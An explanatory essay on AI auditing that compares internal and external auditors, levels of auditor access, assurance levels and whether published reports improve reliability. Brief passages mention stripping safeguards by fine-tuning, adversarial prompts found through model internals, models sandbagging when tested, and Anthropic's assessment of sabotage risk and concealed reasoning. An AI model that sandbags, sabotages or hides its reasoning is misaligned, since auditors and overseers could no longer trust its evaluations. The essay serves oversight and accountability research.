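# Internal and external AI auditors, and whether publishing their reports makes AI more reliable

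## What is an AI audit, and what would it mean for a published report to build reliability?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, in a structured way against stated criteria, and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Auditors may work for the company that built the system, or they may be outside consultants, government testers, academics or journalists. Their report explains what they examined and how, what they found, and where their conclusion doesn't apply. Companies keep many of these reports private and publish others, sometimes with passages removed.

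Advocates of auditing tend to promise both that people will have more confidence in AI and that AI will work better. Either can happen without the other, so evidence that people feel reassured does not show whether AI works better.

### What counts as an audit

Auditing is much older than AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Suppose a developer's published policy promises that every new model will be tested before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks. That promise is the criterion. The auditor collects evidence (test logs, release dates, interviews with the staff who ran the tests), compares it with the promise and records a finding, perhaps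 that the company released one model four days before its tests finished. The auditor then uses all the findings to draw a conclusion about the company being audited (the auditee).

An audit's criteria have to be set before the auditor collects any information. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, states that without stated requirements an auditor would not know which information to collect. An auditor who chose the criteria afterwards could also reach almost any verdict.

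An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests a model and produces a measurement. Examples include a set of exam questions or a day of attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. It treats audits as assessments that can combine evaluation with verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. Under either definition, someone has to state what score is good enough before 90% on a medical test can count as a pass. Someone also has to check that the tested model behaves like the product a hospital would buy, with its filters and surrounding software. Checks of the full product are rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026)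 cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC calls the same statement a "declaration" when a company makes it about its own product. An audit can provide the basis for a certificate, but it may also find that the requirements are not met, in which case the body does not issue one. ISO/IEC adds that the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

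AI companies also publish descriptions of their models, usually called "system cards" or "model cards". These can be quite detailed and often include evaluation results, some of them from outsiders, but they are still the company's account of itself. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, often omit the methods, and in some cases leave the evaluators unnamed.

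In practice, people use "audit" much more loosely than these definitions suggest. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to how its parts and surroundings fit together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one, and the proposals included scorecards, simulations, mobile applications and plug-ins. Other writers prefer "assurance". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for those plus examinations of the process that produced it, partly because "audit" has a punitive ring. A company's announcement that its system has passed an audit therefore conveys very little unless it also gives the criteria, the evidence and the identity of the auditor.

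### Internal, second-party and external auditors

An internal auditor is an employee of the company whose system they examine. Standards bodies call an audit of this kind a first-party audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and organisations that audit algorithms, lists teams at Microsoft, Google, Snap and Twitter among its examples. Internal auditors have close access to the system and can raise problems before release, but outsiders seldom learn what they found or whether anyone acted on it.

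An external auditor works outside the company it audits. The company may hire the auditor, a government may appoint one, or an auditor may act uninvited. The best-known uninvited audit is probably the 2016 analysis by ProPublica, a group of investigative journalists, of a score that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

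ISO calls a customer that audits its supplier a second-party auditor. An example is a hospital that examines a diagnostic tool before buying it. The hospital is outside the developer, but ISO distinguishes it from a fully independent third party because it has an interest in using the product.

These labels cause confusion because much of the AI literature uses them differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* defines a second-party auditor as a contractor hired by the auditee, and counts an auditor as third-party only if they have no contract with the auditee. Under ISO's scheme, an independent certification firm is third-party even though its client pays it. The same audit can therefore be third-party under ISO's scheme and second-party under the paper's. In one dispute, pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, marketed a peer-reviewed study of its software as a third-party audit. Researchers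 objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audit but keeps control of the work, ISO/IEC still classes the audit as first-party. The classification depends on who controls the examination, which readers of an audit report usually have to work out from the terms of the engagement, if the company has disclosed them.

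### Why anyone needs an auditor

A company that trains a large AI model knows what data went into it, how much computing power the training took, which safety tests went badly and what customers complain about, but users, regulators and investors mostly do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, gives a rough measure of this gap. The average score was 40 out of 100, and companies were most opaque about training data, computing power and what happens to their models after release. Six of them, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and design, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the drop may partly reflect changes to the index's criteria, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is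 on the Decline* acknowledges.

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should publish more, but that disclosure alone is not enough. Some information is confidential for good reason. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would itself help that person. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) gives private user data as another example. Much of what a company could safely release would also mean little to readers without the relevant expertise.

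An auditor gets round this by examining the restricted material on everyone else's behalf and reporting a conclusion, as financial auditors have long done with company accounts. There is also a commercial argument for audits. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same safety claims at lower cost, which puts the careful one at a competitive disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits would make the difference visible. Their paper is advocacy, and some of its dozens of authors work for organisations that assess AI models, but this does not affect the economic reasoning.

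Even with an audit, people who cannot see the evidence must trust the auditor, who may not have seen all of it either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists lack of information as one of the main obstacles that assurance firms face. Clients hold material back because of commercial confidentiality, because they prioritise shipping the product, or because they do not realise what risks their systems pose. The level of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be, depends heavily on how much information the client shares.

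### Reliability, trust and calibrated trust

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job without causing harm, whatever anyone believes about it. Evidence for it comes from the system's error rates, incidents and results on repeated tests. Trust is people's belief that the system is reliable and their willingness to depend on it, which researchers can assess from survey answers or from whether people hand over a task. Experiments that record how participants react when told about an audit therefore measure trust, and they cannot show that a system improved.

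A case from privacy regulation shows that an assessment can increase trust in a company without improving its conduct. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the scholar Chris Hoofnagle's finding that Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against it during the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Anyone who believed the assessment would have trusted Google more, but it did not improve Google's handling of private data. The assessment was weaker than a proper audit because the assessors measured Google against its own goals, but a member of the public shown a clean result would have had trouble telling the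 difference.

The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, calls this "audit-washing". People can also trust a system more than its reliability justifies when nobody has done anything wrong. Financial auditing has a well-known "expectations gap" in which the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their job as much more modest. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could inherit this problem.

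Calibrated trust, which is high when a system is reliable and low when it is not, is a better goal for publication than more trust. A damning report on a bad system improves calibration by lowering trust. This helps the public even if the developer changes nothing and the system fails as often as before. Conversely, a company can make a system more reliable by repairing a fault that no outsider hears about, which leaves trust unchanged. The claim that publication "builds reliability" therefore has to mean that systems, or at least the systems people end up using, fail less as a result, not just that people are better informed.

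### Three routes from publication to a better system

Avin and colleagues argue that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Reliability depends almost entirely on the consequences, because a report does not improve software by itself. There seem to be three plausible ways for these consequences to arise.

A developer who knows that a report is coming has a reason to fix the faults before outsiders read about them. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw already tell the vendor and allow time for a fix before they publish. In AI, Brundage and colleagues point to tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These tests found safety problems that developers dealt with before release.

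Such cases show the value of auditing, but publication may have added nothing. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, which suggests that a company may act on a finding without an outside audit. To credit publication with an improvement, one would want a dated record of the faults and repairs, and new tests of the released version, since a developer can patch the auditor's exact examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The most important evidence, and the hardest to get, would be a comparison with similar audits whose reports stayed private. The prospect of publication could even do harm if it leads a company to narrow the audit's scope or show the auditor less.

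**Public pressure after publication** can work if the report embarrasses the developer, or gives regulators, journalists and campaigners something to use, and the developer responds. Facebook's civil rights audit is a discouraging example, though it covered the company's policies more than its algorithms. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018, and the final report, published in July 2020, called its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund sees little progress in the following year and concludes that reputational damage was not enough to force reform. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, wrote in 2021 that it had produced important, tangible outcomes, which later scandals had overshadowed. It is hard to tell who is right because the audit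 set no benchmark for measuring change.

To find evidence for this route, researchers would therefore start by running the same test on the same system before and after publication. They would also need to run it on comparable systems that the report did not name. AI products change every few months anyway, so without that comparison an ordinary upgrade would look like a response to criticism.

**Customers moving to better systems.** Buyers read the reports and prefer the products that did well, and developers who lose sales either improve or shrink. This can raise the reliability of the AI in use even if no individual system gets better. Of the three ways a report could build reliability, this is the only one that needs the public's trust to match how reliable the products are. A developer can fix a fault before a report comes out, or give in to a campaign, without any customer changing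 their mind about the product.

For this to work, though, customers have to be able to get the report, understand it, compare it with reports on rival products and switch to an alternative. HireVue, another company that screens job candidates, required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Sales or procurement records would have to show that buyers switched after publication and because of it, which is hard to establish because prices and capabilities also change all the time. Someone would then have to check that the products they switched to fail less often and don't merely have more flattering reports.

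## What do internal auditors do, and how independent can they be?

Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm suggests that internal scrutiny can stop a faulty system even if no report is published. How often that happens depends on what the auditors can examine, whom they report to and whether anyone has to act on what they find. Banks and other large companies have dealt with these questions for much longer than AI developers have.

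### The internal audit function

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a specific team rather than any audit by a company's own staff. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), this team checks whether the company's ways of managing risk work. It reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee, so that it does not answer to the executives whose work it checks.

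Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association. The managers who make and sell the product are responsible for its risks. Specialist staff, in compliance or security for example, advise those managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and take no part in running the business.

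Suppose a developer has trained a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The product team builds the safeguards, and the risk staff check them against company policy. An internal auditor would ask whether those checks could have detected a failure and whether anyone overruled a bad result, then report the findings to the board.

Boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, tells it how far to trust that assessment. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett admits it is hard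 to know what an internal audit team would have changed.

Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may simply be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. There was nothing comparable to study in AI as of 2024, when Schuett concluded from public information that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. According to Reuters, six companies have since agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026, but a safety team does not necessarily audit anything or report to the board.

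### Auditing one product, step by step

Schuett's auditors examine how a company manages risk. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for auditing a single AI product before its launch. All but one of them worked at Google. They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when it detects a smile, and the other wants software that screens for child abuse. The audit criteria are the consultancy's own ethical principles, including safety, fairness and privacy.

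The audit begins with **scoping**, in which the auditors work out what the system is for and whom it could hurt. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes the likely harms and their severity. The worst outcome for the photo booth is unhappy customers, whereas a bad screening tool could separate a family or leave a child to die. Raji and colleagues want domain experts and marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions.

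**Mapping** establishes who built what and how the parts fit together. It produces a stakeholder map, a diagram of the system, a review of existing development records and notes from interviews with the engineers. Auditors interview the engineers because one team's choice of dataset and another's choice of model design can each be sensible but cause harm in combination. The auditors also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them for testing. For the smile detector, one likely failure is that it excludes people with autism, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

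The auditors then collect the documents that the engineers should already have written and tick them off on a checklist. The paper calls this stage **artifact collection**. The main documents are the model card and a datasheet, which explains where the training data came from and what it contains. In the smile-detector example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Documents are often scattered or missing, in which case the auditors may make the product team write them after the fact, or write them themselves.

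In the **testing** stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked highest. They test the smile detector with images designed to confuse it. They run the screening tool on a range of profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They document the test results and make a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity.

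During **reflection**, the auditors compare those results with the principles from the start of the audit. They update the risk analysis and work with the engineers on a plan for repairs. They also collect all the audit's documents in a design history file and summarize it in a report. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces, ask customers for permission and go ahead. The consultancy might delay the child-abuse project or drop it.

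The procedure is thorough, and it places the audit where cancelling a product costs least. But both clients are invented, so the paper shows how such an audit could run and provides no evidence that products audited this way fail less. Raji and colleagues also do not say how close the smile detector's error rates for different groups must be for it to pass, though they acknowledge that engineers will ask. Because a company using the procedure writes its own principles and sets its own thresholds, it can pass almost any product.

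Another problem is that auditors who write missing documents and help plan repairs are then partly checking their own work. Under the Three Lines Model, risk staff would arguably do much of this writing and planning, and someone else would audit it afterwards.

### Building the function at a frontier developer

Schuett argued that frontier developers should have an internal audit function but left open how to set one up. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) break that problem into four choices: what to audit, who does the work, how often, and what information the auditors can see. They wrote partly with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

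Auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues find a different weakness in each.

| What auditors examine | A typical question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the company's tests reveal the model's dangerous abilities? | Fastest, as people keep finding new ways round safeguards | Whether someone could steal the model's weights |
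| The surrounding systems | Would monitoring detect misuse, and could staff contain it? | More slowly | How often attempts to defeat the model's safeguards succeed |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work at all |

Governance audits are the cheapest and disrupt engineers least, so they will be tempting. Gomez and colleagues point to Equifax, which suffered a major data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities it had left unpatched. An auditor who read only the policies could easily have been satisfied. Gomez and colleagues suggest that combining all three kinds of audit gives the most durable assurance, at the highest cost. These ratings are their judgement, since no frontier developer had published experience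 they could measure.

Their sample audit plan allots 100 days in the first quarter to the company's tests for cyberattack skills, 100 in the second to the filters that block harmful outputs, and 80 in the third to incident response. In a sample finding, the company has deleted conversation logs under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. The auditors rate the problem as medium, recommend keeping logs of flagged sessions for longer (90 days, for example), and record which team must fix it. Users would not notice this fault, but it makes a repeat incident more likely.

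Annual audits are standard in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. They propose reviewing governance yearly and faster-moving areas more often, with some automated checks and unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks. More auditing is not always better, because every round of interviews and document requests takes engineers away from other work, including safety work.

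An in-house audit team knows the company and can keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may accuse it of lacking independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive material and may be selling consultancy to the same client. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company could then restrict the most sensitive evidence to its own auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone. Companies can change the mix over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

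Outside specialists add expertise and some credibility, but the company still controls the audit, so it remains a first-party one.

### What insiders can see, and what works against them

Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, records, property and people they need. External auditors often have far less access. Raji and colleagues describe some who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot inspect its training data or earlier versions because the company treats them as trade secrets.

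Insiders can also interview staff and read incident records, so they can discover that employees have been ignoring a written procedure. Gomez and colleagues explain that without this evidence, an audit can establish that a control is well designed but not that anyone uses it. They recommend that auditors offer only limited assurance, and explain why, when developers will not share technical evidence even with their own auditors.

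Internal auditors' greatest advantage is probably timing. They can recommend abandoning a product before it harms anyone, and they are still there a year later to check whether the engineers made the promised repairs.

Internal auditors also depend on the company for their careers. Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence audit teams that are officially independent. Gomez and colleagues propose giving auditors direct access to the board, incentives that do not depend on releasing models, and a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped to build. The cooling-off period may be hard to maintain because few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and the obvious recruits are the developer's own engineers.

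Commercial deadlines create pressure even when nobody intends to interfere. Several frontier developers have promised to pause development or release if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have strong incentives to judge the safeguards adequate. Auditors may also face pressure to hurry. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have delayed the release by further weeks or months if it had found flaws in those assessments.

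Reporting directly to the board makes it harder for executives to suppress a finding before the directors see it. This does not help the public, because the board can also keep the report private, and an auditor who released it without permission would be acting as a whistleblower. Outsiders therefore mostly see internal findings that a company chose to release, which may not be representative. Anthropic and Twitter have both published such findings, and Twitter's were much more awkward for the company.

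### Anthropic's review of its own risk report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe by acting on its own, against its developer's intentions. Anthropic (2025) judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" for its model Claude Opus 4. With the report, it published a review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for ways Anthropic's safety methods could fail.

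Anthropic let the team read every passage removed from the public version of the report and asked it whether the removals were appropriate. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by someone who worked on the report, says the team also checked the report's facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence, as did an outside review by the nonprofit METR (2025). In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they did not agree with every criticism and published without waiting for a consensus.

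The conclusion was convenient for Anthropic, but the main report also says that the company's training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which Anthropic used as part of its evidence that the model was not hiding anything. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about the training, and this became clear only when METR asked about it. The internal reviewers apparently had not cleared up the misunderstanding, despite their extensive access. Similarly, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's own alignment assessment had not caught.

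Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both sets of reviewers led them to revise their account of the threats, and supported changes to Anthropic's training meant to make later models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes were under way before the report came out, so they are better evidence that review helps than that publication does. They also do not show how much the internal team contributed.

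The exercise was not a severe test of the team's independence. Opus 4 was already in use, and Anthropic's policy did not yet require a report of this kind, so a harsher review would not have delayed a launch. The announcement does not mention a reporting line to the board. The same team wrote a separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic chose not to publish that report, though it gave METR a copy.

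### Twitter's study of its own feed

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank posts in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Only Twitter could have set up this experiment, because it controlled which feed people saw.

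The researchers measured how much further legislators' posts travelled on the ranked feed, using posts from seven countries between April and August 2020. A score of 0% means a post was equally likely to reach people on either feed, and 100% means it was twice as likely to reach them on the ranked one. In six of the countries, ranking gave the main right-wing party a bigger boost than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives scored 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Britain the Conservatives scored 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

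These figures are easy to over-interpret, because the study found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. That is compatible with the party-level result because a party's combined reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. The researchers thought the measured differences were probably too small, since people on the old feed still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared.

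The researchers were quite open about the study's methods and limits, and they disclosed that one of them had been a paid consultant to Twitter. The main result was inconvenient for Twitter, which had good reason to want to look politically neutral. The researchers also found no evidence that ranking favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties, which was a more welcome result for the company.

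Huszár and colleagues call their work an audit, but they set no limit on acceptable amplification, so the feed could neither pass nor fail. They also did not identify the cause of the difference. Silicon Republic's *Twitter algorithm amplifies right-wing voices, study finds* quotes a Twitter blog post saying that "further root cause analysis is required" to work out which changes might help. Twitter had published an unflattering result about its own product but had not committed to fixing the problem.

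## What can external auditors establish, and how much access do they need?

What external auditors can establish depends largely on what the company shows them and how long they have to examine it. An outsider studying Twitter's feed, for example, would have had to open accounts and watch what appeared in them.

### The main kinds of external auditor

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. The nonprofits tend to specialise. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. The nonprofits usually work under a confidential contract with the developer that sets out what they may test and publish. Some take developers' money, and nearly all depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model. Commercial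 security firms also check some developers' computer systems against long-established standards, but methods for assessing dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights, are much less mature.

Among the government institutes that test models before release, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far fewer resources. Officials can handle classified information more easily than a nonprofit can, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But developers have mostly taken part in these tests voluntarily, so the institutes have needed their goodwill too.

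Academics, campaigners and journalists who test a public product uninvited can choose their own questions and publish without permission, but they usually have only a customer's access. A company's terms of use may also forbid the probing they want to do. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who do such probing in good faith.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that promised the White House they would have internal safety teams (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor also doesn't determine how much access the auditor will get.

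### What each kind of access reveals

Software testers have long distinguished between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies these terms to AI and adds two more.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | How the system responds to the inputs the auditor thought of |
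| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Where to search for inputs that cause failures |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model through the developer's servers, without being able to copy it | Nearly everything that white-box access reveals |
| White-box | Inspect, modify and copy the model itself | How the model works inside, and what it can do without its safeguards |
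| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results | Why a fault arose, and what the company did about it |

Some other definitions of white-box access include training data, which Casper and colleagues treat as outside the box.

Some researchers argue that black-box tests are not enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system can receive a practically unlimited range of inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and some failures occur only with inputs that nobody would think to try. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal workings, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and use those calculations to find a prompt that causes it. The prompt may look like gibberish that someone typing plausible questions would almost certainly never find.

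Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers removed almost all of a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does this learns what the model could do for someone who stole it, while one who can only chat with the model may just see a refusal.

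Casper and colleagues' argument is less convincing when it turns to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but an untested question might still reveal a difference. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups at all. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base any pandering on, which is much stronger evidence. But a capable chatbot's internal activity will almost certainly reflect what a user has just told it, so the check would rarely rule out pandering. They also acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models' workings is an unsolved problem. The case for white-box access seems stronger for attacks and fine-tuning,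 which already work.

Outside-the-box access takes less technical skill to use and may be just as valuable. Learning that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data can suggest which biases an auditor should test for. The company's own test results show what it has already tested for. Researchers who examined some widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to find by questioning a finished model.

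*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box testing because it shows how a system actually behaves, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when an auditor needs more. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want to add to black-box tests rather than replace them. Black-box auditors can also use white-box research. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working out prompts on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

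The main argument against deeper access is that models and trade secrets might leak. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, having auditors work on the developer's premises, and making auditors legally liable for breaches. There are precedents in other industries, such as nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit facilities. A developer's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since rival AI companies regularly try to recruit them.

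### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

The limits of black-box testing are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an auditor asks a medical chatbot 1,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, and each question is an independent trial, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1,000. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so they solve

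(1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. The same shortcut works for any large number of trials: after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

If a test shows only that a chatbot's failure rate is below 0.3%, and people use the chatbot a million times a day, it could be giving anywhere from zero to almost 3,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower that upper bound to one a day, the auditor would need about three million trials without a dangerous answer.

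Even this is too optimistic, because real testing rarely meets the formula's assumptions. The trials may not be independent. If the auditor wrote 20 questions and reworded each 50 times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the test effectively contains 20 trials and the upper bound is about 14%.

The questions also need to be a random sample of real use. An auditor's questions are probably short and well spelled, whereas patients ramble, don't mention their medication and come back to the subject an hour later. Attackers are a worse problem because they deliberately search for failures. A prompt that would turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations can become common within a day if someone posts it online. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. Some models may also deliberately perform worse when tested, which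 researchers call sandbagging.

More trials of the same kind don't solve any of these problems. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee a black-box system's behaviour. But a single failure disproves a claim that the system never fails. Black-box testing is therefore much better at exposing an unsafe product than at certifying a safe one, which is why uninvited auditors can matter so much despite their poor access.

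### Four levels of assurance

How thorough an audit is depends on its duration, methods and scope as well as the auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues combine these factors in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors take less on trust at each successive level.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
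| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, incident records and staff from several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
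| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the company, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, spend a limited time trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and interview a few key staff. For everything else, they rely largely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

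At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it reported the results fairly, and they compare its policies with records of its decisions. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, so AAL-2 is arguably the first level at which a good result should reassure customers much. Auditors at this level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

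AAL-3 auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also track how the company uses its computing power, which is called "compute accounting". Training a large model takes so much computing power that a secret training run should leave a gap in the records. At AAL-4, the auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control, and suggest it could one day be used to verify an AI agreement between the US and China.

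A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

The table is also more speculative than it looks. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their costs, and what auditors could detect at the upper levels is a prediction. In January 2026, when the paper was written, auditors had carried out only a few early pilots at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 was at least very difficult, and AAL-4 was infeasible for the time being. They make the fairly modest recommendation that AAL-1 be a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

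### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a finding can be true of one component but misleading about the company's overall risk. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four versions of it.

The first problem is **portfolio blindness**, which occurs when auditors don't see all the systems a developer runs. These include research models, previews for business partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Auditors may correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but never see a riskier system that the company's engineers use every day.

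**Configuration drift** can make a finding out of date even when the model stays the same. The company may relax a filter, connect the model to a new search engine or send some users' questions to a cheaper model at busy times. Suppose auditors find that a chatbot can't help with cyberattacks, and two weeks later the company gives it the ability to run code. Their report was right about the system they tested, but the company no longer runs that system.

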